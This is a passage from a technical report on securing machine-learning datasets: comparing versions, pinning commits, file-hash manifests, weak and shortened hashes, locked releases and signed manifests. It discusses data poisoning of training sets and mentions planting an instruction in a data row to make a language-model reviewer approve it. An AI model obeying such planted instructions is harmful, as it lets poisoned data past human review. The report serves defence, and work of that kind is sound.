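| Hugging Face's chunk storage | A chunk of about 64 kilobytes | At most a few hundred new chunks |
| Dolt | A single value | 250 rows, each with its old and new label |

The command `dvc diff` lists the files added, deleted, renamed or modified between two commits. If each image in a dataset is a separate file, this list shows which images changed. If the dataset is stored in a few large tables, it shows only that the tables changed. lakeFS adds Git-like branches and commits to large online storage systems, and its comparison has the same strengths and weaknesses. Both tools keep the old version available, so a team can run its own row-level diff.

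Dolt, a database with a version history, comes closest to what a reviewer needs. It can show the old and new value in every changed cell. It matches rows by a key that the user defines. If the table has no key, an altered row appears as one deletion and one addition. Few publishers distribute their datasets in Dolt. A team can import the two versions itself, but for a single comparison the Python program above is probably less work.

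Hugging Face has begun to store large files as chunks of about 64 kilobytes, so a 20-gigabyte file has about 312,500 of them. After a small change, the Hub needs to store only the new chunks. In principle, comparing the chunks of two versions could narrow the search for changed records, since a chunk of short film reviews might hold only 60 or 70 records. But Hugging Face presents chunks as a way to save storage and speed up transfers, and a list of chunks would still not show which records had changed.

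Comparing chunks also works poorly with ordinary Parquet files, for the same reason as any other comparison of bytes. Publishers can now configure common Python tools to write Parquet files so that a small change affects fewer chunks. This makes uploads smaller, but a person still can't read the difference between two files.

For many teams, the most convenient tool is a database program that can read Parquet files directly. *Data Studio* mentions one called DuckDB, which runs queries in SQL, a common database language. This query lists every row that is in the new version but not in the old one:

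```sql
SELECT * FROM read_parquet('new/*.parquet')
EXCEPT ALL
SELECT * FROM read_parquet('old/*.parquet');
```

Swapping the two folders gives the removed rows. `ALL` makes the program take duplicates into account. The query compares columns by position, so if the publisher has changed their order, the user must list the columns by name. Downloading the original files is also safer than using the Parquet copies that the Hub creates for its preview, because those copies cover only the first 5 gigabytes of a dataset published in another format.

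### Letting a program do the reading

A program can check every changed row instead of a sample. For example, it can look for labels that don't fit the text, or use a language model to compare the old and new versions of each record and flag changes that seem unjustified.

Such checks work much better on a diff than on the whole dataset. Imagine a program that flags 80 percent of poisoned rows but also 1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag 200 of the 250 poisoned rows in every case, but the number of false alarms depends on how many rows it has to check:

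| Rows checked | Poisoned rows flagged | Harmless rows flagged | Share of flagged rows that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 changed rows | 200 | About 200 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 changed rows | 200 | About 10,000 | 2% |
| All 10,000,000 rows | 200 | About 100,000 | 0.2% |

A person can read 400 flagged rows in an afternoon and would find that half are bad, but 100,000 flagged rows would be almost as hard to review by hand as the full dataset.

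The 80 percent is an assumption, and a real program may do much worse. Clean-label poisoning would probably get past a language model that reads one record at a time, just as it gets past checks for wrong labels. Giving the model the summaries and a group of changed rows from the same source may help, but the model would still be unlikely to detect subliminal learning.

An attacker could also write an instruction into a changed row telling a language model reviewer to approve it. The team should therefore use the model's answers only to flag additional rows for inspection, not to exclude any. While it reads the rows, the model should have no access to passwords or the internet, and it should not be able to accept the update itself.

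A team can measure how well a human or automated reviewer spots poisoned rows. It copies the diff, adds 50 rows altered in ways an attacker might choose, and counts how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 10 of the 50 has a recognition rate of about 20 percent for that kind of change, which lowers the 92 percent chance from the sampling table to 39 percent. The test doesn't measure how well the reviewer spots kinds of poison the team didn't think of, and the team must delete the planted rows before anyone trains on the data.

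## Requesting a dataset by its content hash

Once a team has compared two versions of a dataset and accepted one, it needs every later run to use exactly those files. Most of the work takes one line of code. Hinds and Kammel give this example as the remedy for the unpinned downloads in their audit:

```python
load_dataset("org/dataset", revision="d2e6a8b3c5f2f4e8a73bfc74d9978f6c1f8d67b4")
```

They slightly overstate the protection when they call such requests immune to upstream manipulation. The owner can no longer redirect the request by moving a tag, but the commit may have contained poisoned data from the start. The training program may also read different files from the ones the script requested, for example because of the offline cache fault described earlier or because someone edited the local copy. To detect such a mismatch, the team needs to compute and store its own manifest.

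### From a version name to a manifest

Suppose the toy dataset of film reviews is on the Hugging Face Hub as "org/reviews". On Monday, the researcher looks up the tag once and prints the commit it points to:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

print(HfApi().dataset_info("org/reviews", revision="v1.0").sha)
```

She copies all 40 characters into her code and mentions the tag only in a comment. An abbreviated hash isn't enough, because someone could create a branch with the same short name. If she uses `git ls-remote` instead, she may see two hashes for one tag, since some tags have a hash of their own. She needs the one on the line that ends in `^{}`.

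She then downloads that commit into an empty folder and writes the manifest. The code needs Python 3.11 or later and an existing folder called "manifests":

```python
import hashlib, json
from pathlib import Path
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

COMMIT = "a4f9..."  # v1.0 on Monday; write out all 40 characters

def make_manifest(folder):
    files = {}
    for path in sorted(Path(folder).rglob("*")):
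        name = path.relative_to(folder).as_posix()
        if path.is_file() and not name.startswith(".cache/huggingface/"):
            with open(path, "rb") as f:
                files[name] = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
    return files

snapshot_download("org/reviews", repo_type="dataset",
                  revision=COMMIT, local_dir="data/reviews")
text = json.dumps(make_manifest("data/reviews"), indent=1, sort_keys=True)
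Path("manifests/reviews.json").write_text(text)
```

The function skips the folder where the download client keeps its own records. It includes the README, because a README on the Hub can contain settings that determine which files the loader assigns to the training and test sets. Someone who edits those settings can change what a script loads without modifying any of the tables.

The manifest belongs in the project's code repository, where the dataset's owner can't edit it and the team can see who changed it.

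### Following one altered file to a failed check

The training script runs this check before it opens any data:

```python
expected = json.loads(Path("manifests/reviews.json").read_text())
actual = make_manifest("data/reviews")
changed = sorted(name for name in expected.keys() | actual.keys()
                 if expected.get(name) != actual.get(name))
if changed:
    raise SystemExit(f"Files differ from the manifest: {changed}")
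```

On Wednesday the owner changes one label in the training file and moves "v1.0" to the new commit. On Friday a colleague sets up a second machine. She downloads the dataset by its tag, puts the files in the expected folder and starts the training script. The script computes these hashes, again invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the colleague's file |
|---|---|---|
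| README.md | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| test.csv | 2f60 | 2f60 |
| train.csv | 91ab | e07d |

The script prints `Files differ from the manifest: ['train.csv']` and stops. Without the manifest check, it would have missed the change. Hashes stored in Nixpkgs exposed three changed software packages in the same way.

The colleague should download the pinned commit into an empty folder and run the check on that copy, rather than rerun the manifest code, which would only make the error disappear. The new copy passes, so she can compare it with the old one row by row and find the changed review.

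Many people use `sha256sum -c` for this purpose. It detects altered and missing files, but it checks only the files on its list. If someone adds "train2.csv" to the folder, the command reports no problem, and a training script that reads every table in the folder will use the extra rows. The Python check would stop because it compares the file names in both directions, from the list to the folder and from the folder to the list.

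Checking takes little time for most datasets. At 400 megabytes per second, a modest speed for SHA-256 on a recent computer, hashing 20 gigabytes takes 50 seconds. For a dataset of many terabytes, a team might check the files once, when it copies them to the training machines, and then prevent further changes.

The check should come before the file is opened, because opening some kinds of files can run code hidden in them. Lotito and colleagues provide their network datasets in a readable JSON format and a faster binary format made of serialized Python objects, which often carry this risk. They plan to replace the binary format with one that is safer to load.

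### Recording the hash with the results

A manifest may have thousands of lines, so the log of a run needs something shorter. The SHA-256 hash of the manifest itself is a single value that covers every file. In MLflow, a program that records experiments, the researcher can save it as a tag:

```python
text = json.dumps(actual, indent=1, sort_keys=True)
mlflow.set_tag("reviews_commit", COMMIT)
mlflow.set_tag("reviews_manifest", hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
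```

MLflow also has a field for a dataset's digest, or hash. According to MLflow's source code, users can supply their own value, and otherwise the program computes one. But MLflow's database has long limited this field to 36 characters, and a full SHA-256 hash has 64, so it is safer to store the hash in a tag.

A log can include a hash for a dataset and still not show whether the dataset's text has changed. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which one language model judges the answers of others. Every run produces a file with the exact command, the settings, the software versions, the commit hash of JudgeArena's own code, and SHA-256 hashes of the judge's prompts. For the test questions, the file contains a hash of the question numbers. In the published example, a February 2026 run on 30 questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, a reader can use this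 hash to confirm that another run used the same 30 numbers. If someone reworded a question between the two runs but kept its number, the hash would not change.

The researchers say they log "dataset hashes", but their list of fields includes no hash for the text of the questions. They also consider the recorded information enough to reconstruct any evaluation. That is true only if the code at the recorded commit always downloads the same data, which it probably didn't at the time of the example run.

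### JudgeArena's table of dataset revisions

On April 29, 2026, the developer alexrs-cohere pointed out this problem in JudgeArena and proposed a fix (*Pin dataset revisions for reproducibility*, 2026). JudgeArena had pinned only one dataset, ComparIA, a French collection of votes on chatbots' answers. Its other six download calls fetched the current version, so a rewritten dataset could change the results of an identical run.

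The fix collects all the references in one file, `dataset_revisions.py`. These are two of its entries:

```python
"ministere-culture/comparia-votes": "7a40bce496c1f2aa3be4001da85a49cb4743042b",
"CohereLabs/m-ArenaHard": "ab393a96cd0b134a1acfa96e080af31e5e73a393",
```

With a table like this, a reviewer can see every pin on one page, and an update appears as one changed line. A second table in the same file does the same for a raw GitHub link that supplies reference answers for one benchmark.

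In the first draft, ComparIA was still the only pinned dataset. The other entries were set to `None`, which the loader treats as no revision. Someone who checked only that every download call had a `revision` setting might have thought every dataset was pinned. A project maintainer asked for real commits in place of `None`.

The developer then asked which commits the team had used in its experiments, and filled in the latest commit for each dataset. The maintainer explained that the team had pinned ComparIA because it changed all the time, while the other datasets were static and, as far as he knew, had received no new commits. If so, the experiments used the same commits that the developer filled in. A reader can check this by comparing the dates in each dataset's commit history with the dates of the experiments.

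While the proposal was under review, one dataset moved from "geoalgo/llmjudge" to "judge-arena/judge-arena-dataset". The developers verified that both names led to the same Git history, then changed the name and kept the commit hash. This is a good way to handle any renamed dataset, because if the new name belonged to a stranger with different data, the old commit would not exist there and the download would fail.

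The team merged the change on June 16, 2026. The commit hash of JudgeArena's code now identifies the table, and therefore the datasets, unless the user overrides a revision or reuses older local files. The developer also planned to record the revisions directly in each run's log. The table contains commit hashes but no hashes of individual files, so a team that needs protection against a faulty local copy still has to add a manifest.

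### What each identifier covers

Tools use "hash" and "digest" for values that cover very different things. This table describes how DVC, Weights & Biases and MLflow have worked for some years, but readers should check the descriptions against the version they use.

| Identifier | Hash function | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit on the Hub | SHA-1 | All files in the repository and its earlier history |
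| Git LFS hash | SHA-256 | One complete file |
| DVC hash | MD5 | One complete file, or a list of the files in a folder with their hashes |
| Weights & Biases artifact digest | MD5 | The list of files with their checksums |
| MLflow digest of a table | MD5, cut to 8 characters | The first 10,000 rows, the number of rows and the column names |
| JudgeArena's hash of indices | SHA-256 | The numbers of the questions, without their text |

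An attacker with no knowledge of cryptography can alter 250 labels after row 10,000 of a table without changing MLflow's digest. The digest is still useful for telling apart datasets that differ in obvious ways, which may be all its developers intended.

OSV's *CVE-2026-10803* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, classifies the digest's hash function as weak in MLflow versions up to 3.10.0. An attacker would need access to the local machine, and the entry rates the flaw as difficult to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2026-10803* has the same description, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Neither entry names the hash function or mentions the row limit. The limit seems more serious for a dataset user, because an attacker can exploit it just by editing the right rows.

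This short test shows whether an installed copy of MLflow ignores later rows:

```python
import mlflow, pandas as pd

df = pd.DataFrame({"label": ["negative"] * 20_000})
before = mlflow.data.from_pandas(df).digest
df.loc[19_999, "label"] = "positive"
print(before == mlflow.data.from_pandas(df).digest)
```

If it prints `True`, changing the last label did not change the digest. A team can test any tool with unclear documentation the same way, by changing one value at the end of a large file and checking whether the identifier changes.

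### Can a publisher prepare two files with the same hash?

MD5 and SHA-1 both have known weaknesses, but whether these matter depends on who wants to replace the file, and when.

If an attacker steals a maintainer's token a year after a dataset's release, users have already recorded the genuine file's hash, so the attacker needs a different file with the same hash. A hash function that makes this infeasible has second-preimage resistance. Nobody has published a practical way to create such a file for MD5 or SHA-1, so even an old MD5 hash offers decent protection against this attacker.

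A dishonest publisher has an easier task, because they can create a harmless file and a poisoned one together before release and adjust both until their hashes match. Users approve the harmless file and record its hash. The publisher later swaps the files, and every hash check still passes. A hash function is collision-resistant if finding any such pair is infeasible. MD5 is no longer collision-resistant, since people can now produce matching pairs on an ordinary computer.

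The attacker has to insert specially computed bytes into both files to make their hashes match. In a table of film reviews, these bytes would look like nonsense characters, which a reviewer might notice. Images and other binary files often have room for bytes that no program displays.

The same trick is possible with SHA-1, but expensive. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, and by 2020 others had cut the cost of such attacks to tens of thousands of dollars. Git now detects files made by the known methods. Large files on the Hub are further protected because Git stores only a short text containing their SHA-256 hash, which leaves little room for the inserted bytes. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

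Shortening a hash weakens it far more than the choice of function does. Eight characters allow 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion. A publisher could make 65,536 variants of a harmless file and as many of a poisoned one, for instance by adding spaces in different places. That gives 4.3 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has matching hashes is about 63 percent. Here are the results for a computer that can try a million variants per second:

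| Hash | Publisher prepares two files in advance | Attacker replaces an existing file |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters of any hash | Under a second | About 72 minutes on average |
| Full MD5 | Practical with known methods | No practical method known |
| Full SHA-1 | Possible at high cost | No practical method known |
| Full SHA-256 | No method known | No practical method known |

A publisher who wants to poison a dataset probably wouldn't use the two-file trick, since it is simpler to put subtle poison in the first release and hope that nobody finds it. The trick would mainly appeal to a publisher who expects careful reviewers. But full SHA-256 hashes prevent it with no extra effort, so a team has little reason to use anything else for its own manifests.

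### Pinned code that loads unpinned data

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for language models, built on the Inspect framework. Its register lists tests stored in their authors' own repositories. According to Inspect Evals, every entry must contain a full 40-character commit hash, and an automated check confirms that the commit exists. Users download the test's code at that commit and run it.

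This strict rule applies to the code, but the test questions are often a separate download. They can still change if the code at the pinned commit calls `hf_dataset` without a revision. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also automatically reviews each new or changed entry, checking such things as whether the description fits the code and whether the code steals passwords. The published list of checks doesn't include dataset revisions, so a user should search a registered test's code for unpinned downloads before relying on it.

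The register can also list reported scores, each with the commit used to obtain it. That commit may be older than the one users are told to download, because maintainers can update the pin without repeating the evaluation. Anyone reproducing a score should therefore use the commit listed beside it.

Datasets that contain only web links have the same problem, because pinning the list of links does not pin the files they point to. The remedy is to download the files first and then compute the manifest from them.

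### Commits from unmerged proposals

A commit hash identifies a state of the data, but it doesn't show who approved it. On the Hub, other users can propose changes to a public dataset, and the proposed commits are stored in the same repository even if the owner never accepts them. A stranger could propose a poisoned version of "org/reviews", copy the full hash of the proposed commit and recommend it in a forum or a helpful-looking code change. A request pinned to that hash would load the stranger's data, even though it contains the owner's name.

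GitHub has a similar weakness, because users can often reach commits from someone's copy of a repository through the address of the original. Checking that a commit exists, as the Inspect Evals register does, would not necessarily detect that it came from a copy.

The user can check whether the commit is part of the main branch:

```python
commits = HfApi().list_repo_commits("org/reviews", repo_type="dataset",
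                                    revision="main")
print(COMMIT in {c.commit_id for c in commits})
```

A result of `False` can be harmless, because some publishers keep releases on separate branches, such as "v1.1.a1" in bigcode/the-stack. The team can repeat the search on those branches. If the commit isn't on any branch or tag that the owner created, the team should not use it.

### Where the expected hash comes from

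A hash comparison is only as reliable as the expected hash. *C-SafeQA*, a Chinese dataset for testing the safety of language models' answers, has unusually good materials for checking it. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), its Hugging Face repository contains 37,660 records in five files, along with a manifest of file hashes. A program on GitHub verifies the hashes, the number of records and several other properties.

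This will catch a damaged or incomplete download. But someone who can write to the Hugging Face repository can change a record, compute the new hash and put it in the manifest. Unless the program on GitHub contains its own copy of the hashes, it will accept the altered data. The publishers could prevent this by moving the manifest to GitHub, since an attacker would then need access to both accounts. Users can protect themselves by saving the manifest when they first download the data.

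Lotito and colleagues publish a SHA-256 hash for each version of their network datasets and keep release records, which they describe as immutable snapshots of these hashes. They say a match confirms that a dataset is unaltered, which is correct if the reference hash is genuine. But the same project supplies both the hash and the data, so an old copy of a release record saved on someone else's computer would be better evidence than the project's current website.

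Crall printed identifiers for the dog-droppings dataset in the paper, which readers have downloaded and which an intruder on the dataset's host can't change. The paper gives eight-character hashes and a full identifier for IPFS, a network where users request files by content hash from anyone who has a copy. The full identifier is the one to use for security.

### A bad first download and a careless update

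If the first download was already poisoned, later downloads that match the manifest will contain the same poisoned data. Pinning also blocks corrections until someone updates the pin, so a bad first version may stay in use for a long time.

The team can reduce this risk by asking others who use the dataset for their manifests. If a colleague downloaded "v1.0" eight months ago and her hashes match, nobody has replaced the files since then. The files may already have been bad by then, and only examining the data can reveal that. Exchanging manifests is easy even for confidential or very large datasets, because nobody has to send the data.

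The pin can also fail later, when someone replaces the expected hash. In a code review, this change looks like one random string replacing another, and a busy reviewer may approve it with the rest of an update. The danger is greater when a program makes the change. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes a command that developers run before submitting their work, which also refreshes a manifest of assets. The guide doesn't describe what this manifest records. But in any project where such a command rewrites dataset hashes, a developer with a bad copy could replace the correct hashes without noticing.

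The program that checks a manifest should therefore be unable to write one. A separate command should create new manifests, and people should run it only when they have decided to change versions. The reviewer should also see which rows changed.

### Files that change between the check and their use

A training run may read its data for days after the initial check. If the files are on a shared server, a nightly job that synchronises them with "main" could replace them during that time. The simplest precaution is to copy the files to a folder that only this run uses, check the copy and then remove write permission. This prevents accidental changes by people or scripts, but an attacker who controls the same user account can restore the permission.

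Loaders can also read something other than the files that the team checked. The Hugging Face loader usually converts a table to its own format and reuses the converted copy in later runs. If someone has altered that copy, the original files will still match the manifest. The script can avoid this by loading from the checked folder with a new cache for each run:

```python
load_dataset("csv", data_files={"train": "data/reviews/train.csv"},
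             cache_dir="cache/run-42")
```

Many teams tokenize their text once and reuse the token files in dozens of training runs. A manifest of the original dataset doesn't cover those files, so they need their own manifest, created right after tokenization.

For a small file, the script can remove the gap completely by reading the contents once and using the same bytes for both purposes:

```python
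import hashlib, io
from pathlib import Path
import pandas as pd

data = Path("data/questions.csv").read_bytes()
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != EXPECTED:
    raise SystemExit("The test questions have changed")
questions = pd.read_csv(io.BytesIO(data))
```

This suits evaluation data especially well, because test sets are often small. It also works for a file from a raw web link, such as the 200 questions on the former student's website in the earlier example. `EXPECTED` is the hash of the copy that the student confirmed.

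### When the owner deletes the commit

Pinning a dataset doesn't guarantee that it will stay available. The owner may delete it or rewrite the repository's history, and the host may then remove the old commits. If so, the download fails, which is much better than silently receiving different data, but the team still can't repeat its work.

The best protection is to keep a copy of every important dataset, if the licence allows it. If you have no copy, the manifest makes it safe to accept the files from almost anyone, including a former colleague or an unknown mirror. If all the SHA-256 hashes match, they are the same files.

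Crall offers the dog-droppings dataset through IPFS and BitTorrent for similar reasons. Both systems let volunteers host the data and check its integrity during the download. In Crall's tests they were slow and unpredictable compared with rsync, an ordinary program for copying files between computers:

| Method | Average time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rsync | 4.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
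| BitTorrent | 8.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 14.4 hours |
| IPFS | 10.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 24.6 hours |

Hugging Face was faster than rsync, so a team would probably download from there while it can and use the other systems only if the original disappears. Those systems also work only while at least one person keeps sharing the files.

Before restoring a deleted dataset from any of these sources, the team should find out why it was deleted. Owners sometimes remove data because it contains private information or because they discovered it was poisoned.

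## Publishing versions that cannot be moved

Each user has to pin and check a dataset for themselves, and few seem to do it. The maintainer and the host can spare users some of this work by publishing versions that nobody can replace under the same name, or at least by making any replacement visible.

### Releases that the host locks

GitHub introduced immutable releases in August 2025. A release is a page where a maintainer publishes a tag, often with files for download. If the release is immutable, GitHub locks the tag to one commit and blocks changes to the attached files. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, a maintainer can still delete the release and then its tag, but can never reuse the tag's name, even in a new repository with the same name. This should also stop a stranger who registers an abandoned repository name from publishing a new "v1.0" there.

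With each immutable release, GitHub issues a signed record of the tag, the commit hash and the attached files. Users can check a copy downloaded from any site against this record.

The protection is off by default. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) explains that a maintainer can turn it on for one repository or a whole organization, and that older releases stay changeable unless the maintainer republishes them. Rapaport and colleagues point out that the feature doesn't cover tags that people create with Git alone, or copies of the repository on other hosts.

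Locking old releases does not protect users from a malicious new one. The Trivy team turned on release locking for its scanner on March 3, 2026, before publishing version 0.69.3, and that version remained intact through the attack later that month. But according to Wiz's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, a copy of the team's security notice, the attackers published a new release, 0.69.4, and users who requested "latest" received it for about the next three hours.

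Locking versions can also hinder their owner. After the attack, the team deleted the hijacked tags of trivy-action and then couldn't recreate them, because GitHub by then treated them as immutable releases. The team republished most of the original commits under new names, such as "v0.34.0" in place of "0.34.0", so scripts that requested the old names needed editing. For a dataset, this inconvenience seems acceptable, since users whose download fails at least learn that something happened to the version they relied on.

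A maintainer whose data are on the Hugging Face Hub can still use GitHub's immutable releases by publishing only the manifest there. An intruder in the Hub account could not then change the manifest.

### Protected tags and aliases

GitLab, another code-hosting site, lets a project protect tags by name or by pattern, so one rule can cover every tag that begins with "v". According to GitLab's *Protected tags*, only people on the rule's "Allowed to create" list can create or delete such a tag. This prevents accidents and limits how many accounts an attacker could use. But someone on the list, or anyone who steals that person's token, can still delete "v1.0" and create it again on a different commit.

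Weights & Biases has for some years offered something similar for aliases. An administrator can protect an alias such as "production" so that other team members cannot move it. The alias can still move, but fewer people can move it.

### What Hugging Face offers

Hugging Face, the largest public host of machine-learning datasets, does not appear to offer a comparable lock. As of September 2025, its guide to managing repositories explained how to create and delete tags but mentioned no way to protect them. A setting may exist elsewhere or may have been added since. A maintainer can check in a few minutes by creating a tag in a throwaway repository, deleting it, adding a commit and recreating the tag on the new commit. If that works, anyone with write access can move the "v1.0" tag of a real dataset in the same way.

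Hugging Face has made it harder to steal that access. Its *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that automated build systems on GitHub, GitLab and elsewhere can publish to the Hub by proving their identity for each job instead of storing a token. Enterprise organizations can also create service accounts, which belong to the organization rather than a person and have only the permissions that one task needs. Either would make a nightly upload script like the one in the "org/reviews" example safer, but an intruder who can edit the script could still publish whatever they like.

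### Keeping a log of every move

A host that can't prevent a tag from moving could at least record each move where users can see it, as Rapaport and colleagues recommend. The idea predates their study. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of guidelines from French aerospace, railway and other industrial companies, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) asked that every change to a dataset have a justification, a log entry and an identifiable person behind it. They also wanted whoever makes a change to notify the users it may affect.

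An append-only log lets outsiders check that the operator has added entries without removing or rewriting any, whereas with an ordinary log they have to trust everyone who can edit it. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash covers the whole log. Someone who saved last month's final hash can then ask for proof that the current log extends the old one. The operator can also prove that the log contains a particular entry. Both proofs are short. For a log of a million entries, the second takes about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

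The Go programming language has used a public log of this kind since 2019. The log stores a hash of each package version as its servers first received it, so a maintainer who later moves the tag can't give new code without detection to people whose tools check the log. However, the log doesn't distinguish corrections from attacks, and the first copy of a version that its servers receive becomes the reference.

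Hugging Face's documentation does not describe a public log of this kind. Its *Audit Logs* page describes a private log for administrators of organizations on paid plans. As of March 2026, the list of recorded events included deleting a repository and removing a DOI, but not creating, moving or deleting a tag.

A free alternative is a webhook, an automatic message that the Hub sends to a chosen web address when something changes. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, users can watch any repository, not just their own. If someone moved "v1.0" in the toy dataset of film reviews with a forced push, the message should contain this entry:

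```json
{"ref": "refs/tags/v1.0", "oldSha": "a4f9...", "newSha": "18be..."}
```

If the owner instead deleted the tag and created it again, one entry would have an empty `newSha` and a later entry would have an empty `oldSha`. A program that reports only entries with two hashes would miss the move, so it should store the last commit of every tag and compare it with the new one. Each webhook is also limited to 1,000 messages in 24 hours, and an attacker might use up that limit with many tiny commits before moving the tag.

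A small script that runs every day avoids both problems, although it misses a tag that someone moves and moves back between two runs:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

refs = HfApi().list_repo_refs("org/reviews", repo_type="dataset")
with open("tag-log.txt", "a") as log:
    for tag in refs.tags:
        print(datetime.now(timezone.utc).isoformat(),
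              tag.name, tag.target_commit, file=log)
```

Someone other than the maintainer should run the log. If it sits in the maintainer's account, an intruder who gets into that account can edit the log along with the data.

### What a DOI keeps fixed

A DOI makes a dataset's identifier permanent but not its content, although researchers often treat it as the most permanent reference a dataset can have. DataCite's *DOI Persistence* states that DOIs cannot be deleted, but the content behind one can be. The publisher can also redirect a DOI to a different web address, which is necessary when a website moves.

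Archives differ in how strictly they prevent changes to published data. GFBio, a German service for biological data, does not let authors edit a dataset after publication and gives any significantly changed version a new DOI. However, GFBio's *Is it possible to edit published datasets?* says that a curator can correct a minor mistake by hand. Correcting ten answers in a benchmark might well count as minor, and a user who relied on the DOI would not notice the change.

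According to University of Münster's *DOI versioning*, providers mark versions with different DOI endings, such as ".v2" or "/2", and programs can't tell from these endings that two DOIs belong to versions of the same dataset. Publishers should record the relationship in the metadata so that a search service can point readers of the old version to the new one.

Hugging Face lets users request a DOI for a dataset through DataCite. Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* says that datasets with DOIs should persist forever and that only its support team can approve a deletion. This protects users against a dataset suddenly disappearing, but it doesn't pin the version they load, because a script that loads "org/reviews" doesn't use the DOI. When the maintainer registers a new version, the earlier DOI becomes outdated.

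This permanence can cause trouble for honest publishers. In *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a maintainer describes a dataset that combined several openly licensed sources. The owner of one source later withdrew the licence, but the DOI prevented the maintainer from deleting the dataset or making it private. Support staff can resolve such cases. One forum user reports that staff removed a DOI after an email, which let the user change the dataset's status.

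| Host | What a publisher can lock | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The tag and files of an immutable release | Which release is the newest |
| GitLab | Chosen tag names | The same tags, if someone on the list deletes and recreates them |
| Hugging Face | No documented lock for tags; a DOI prevents deletion | Any tag or branch |
| Weights & Biases | Numbered versions and protected aliases | The alias, if an administrator moves it |
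| GFBio | A published dataset | Minor mistakes, which a curator can correct |

### Signing a manifest

Users can check a saved manifest to see whether they have the same files as before, but this doesn't work for a version they have never seen. If the maintainer digitally signs the manifest of each new version, users who know the maintainer's identity can check that the new files come from the same person as the old ones.

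The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for this. It is called OpenSSF Model Signing, but as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature can cover model weights, configuration files and datasets together. With its most convenient option, which relies on a free service called Sigstore, signing and checking work as follows:

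1. The maintainer's program hashes every file in a folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and writes the manifest in a standard form, so the same files always produce the same text.
2. The maintainer logs in with an ordinary account, for example at Google or GitHub. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that links the account to a new key for a few minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest with that key, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public append-only log with the time.
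4. The program saves the manifest, signature and certificate in one small file, which the maintainer publishes beside the data.
5. The user's program checks that the certificate names the expected person and that the signature fits the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files itself and compares every hash.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the layers of the small file in more detail. In practice, the maintainer runs the first command below and the user runs the second:

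```
model_signing sign data/reviews

model_signing verify data/reviews --signature model.sig \
  --identity "maintainer@example.org" \
  --identity_provider "https://accounts.google.com"
```

Sources differ on whether datasets can be signed this way yet. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says the approach can extend to datasets "once the software components are in place", whereas a talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, presented a single manifest for models, datasets and related files. Both can be right. The tool hashes whatever is in a folder, so a maintainer can probably sign a dataset today. But the loaders described in this report don't check signatures on their own, so users get no benefit unless they run the second command.

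The identity in that command is essential. Suppose an attacker has taken over the Hub account that holds the film reviews:

| What the attacker publishes | Result of the user's check |
|---|---|
| An altered training file with the old signature | Fails, because a hash differs |
| An altered training file, signed from the attacker's own account | Fails, because the identity is wrong |
| An altered training file, signed from the maintainer's account | Passes |
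| Last year's files with last year's signature | Passes |

### A valid signature on bad data

The third row covers a maintainer who has lost control of the signing account and one who poisons the data on purpose. In both cases, the signature correctly identifies the account that signed the files but doesn't show whether the labels are right. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats a signature as a claim by a particular person. If the claim turns out to be false, users can trust that person less in future, but this does little to help anyone who has already trained a model on the data.

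The group also notes that an insider could tamper with files between creation and publication, so it recommends signing them as early as possible. For a dataset, this could mean signing the annotators' labels when they hand them in and signing the finished version at release. A user who finds that the labels differ between the two then knows to look for the cause between hand-in and release.

Some of the group's other statements go too far. No signature can make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", although the group says signing does this. If a publisher signs poisoned data, the signature is good evidence of who released it.

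If an automated release process signs everything it builds, an attacker who can start it gets a genuine signature without stealing a key. Attackers released Trivy 0.69.4 by triggering the project's normal release process. The Trivy team's instructions for checking version 0.69.2 therefore include the signing time as well as the signature. Sigstore's log shows that the project signed that version on March 1, 18 days before the attack. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures in their own name that they don't remember making.

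### Old versions and withheld updates

The last row of the table covers attacks that need no stolen signing account. Suppose version 1.0 of the film reviews contained 250 wrong labels and the maintainer corrected them in version 1.1. An attacker who controls the host, or a mirror of it, can exploit the old version in two ways. In a rollback attack, the server offers 1.0 as the newest version to a user who already has 1.1. In a freeze attack, the server hides 1.1 from a user who still has 1.0. In both cases the files are authentic, so all hashes and signatures match.

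The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that grew out of academic research published in 2010, addresses both attacks with four kinds of signed files:

- The root file lists the keys that may sign the others. It can require several people to sign, for example three out of five.
- The targets file lists the data files with their hashes and sizes.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of the targets file, or of several such files if different people are responsible for different parts.
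- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within a day.

The user's program records the highest version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones, which stops the rollback. To continue a freeze, the attacker would need a new timestamp file every day. Once the last genuine one expires, the program reports an error instead of continuing as if there were no update.

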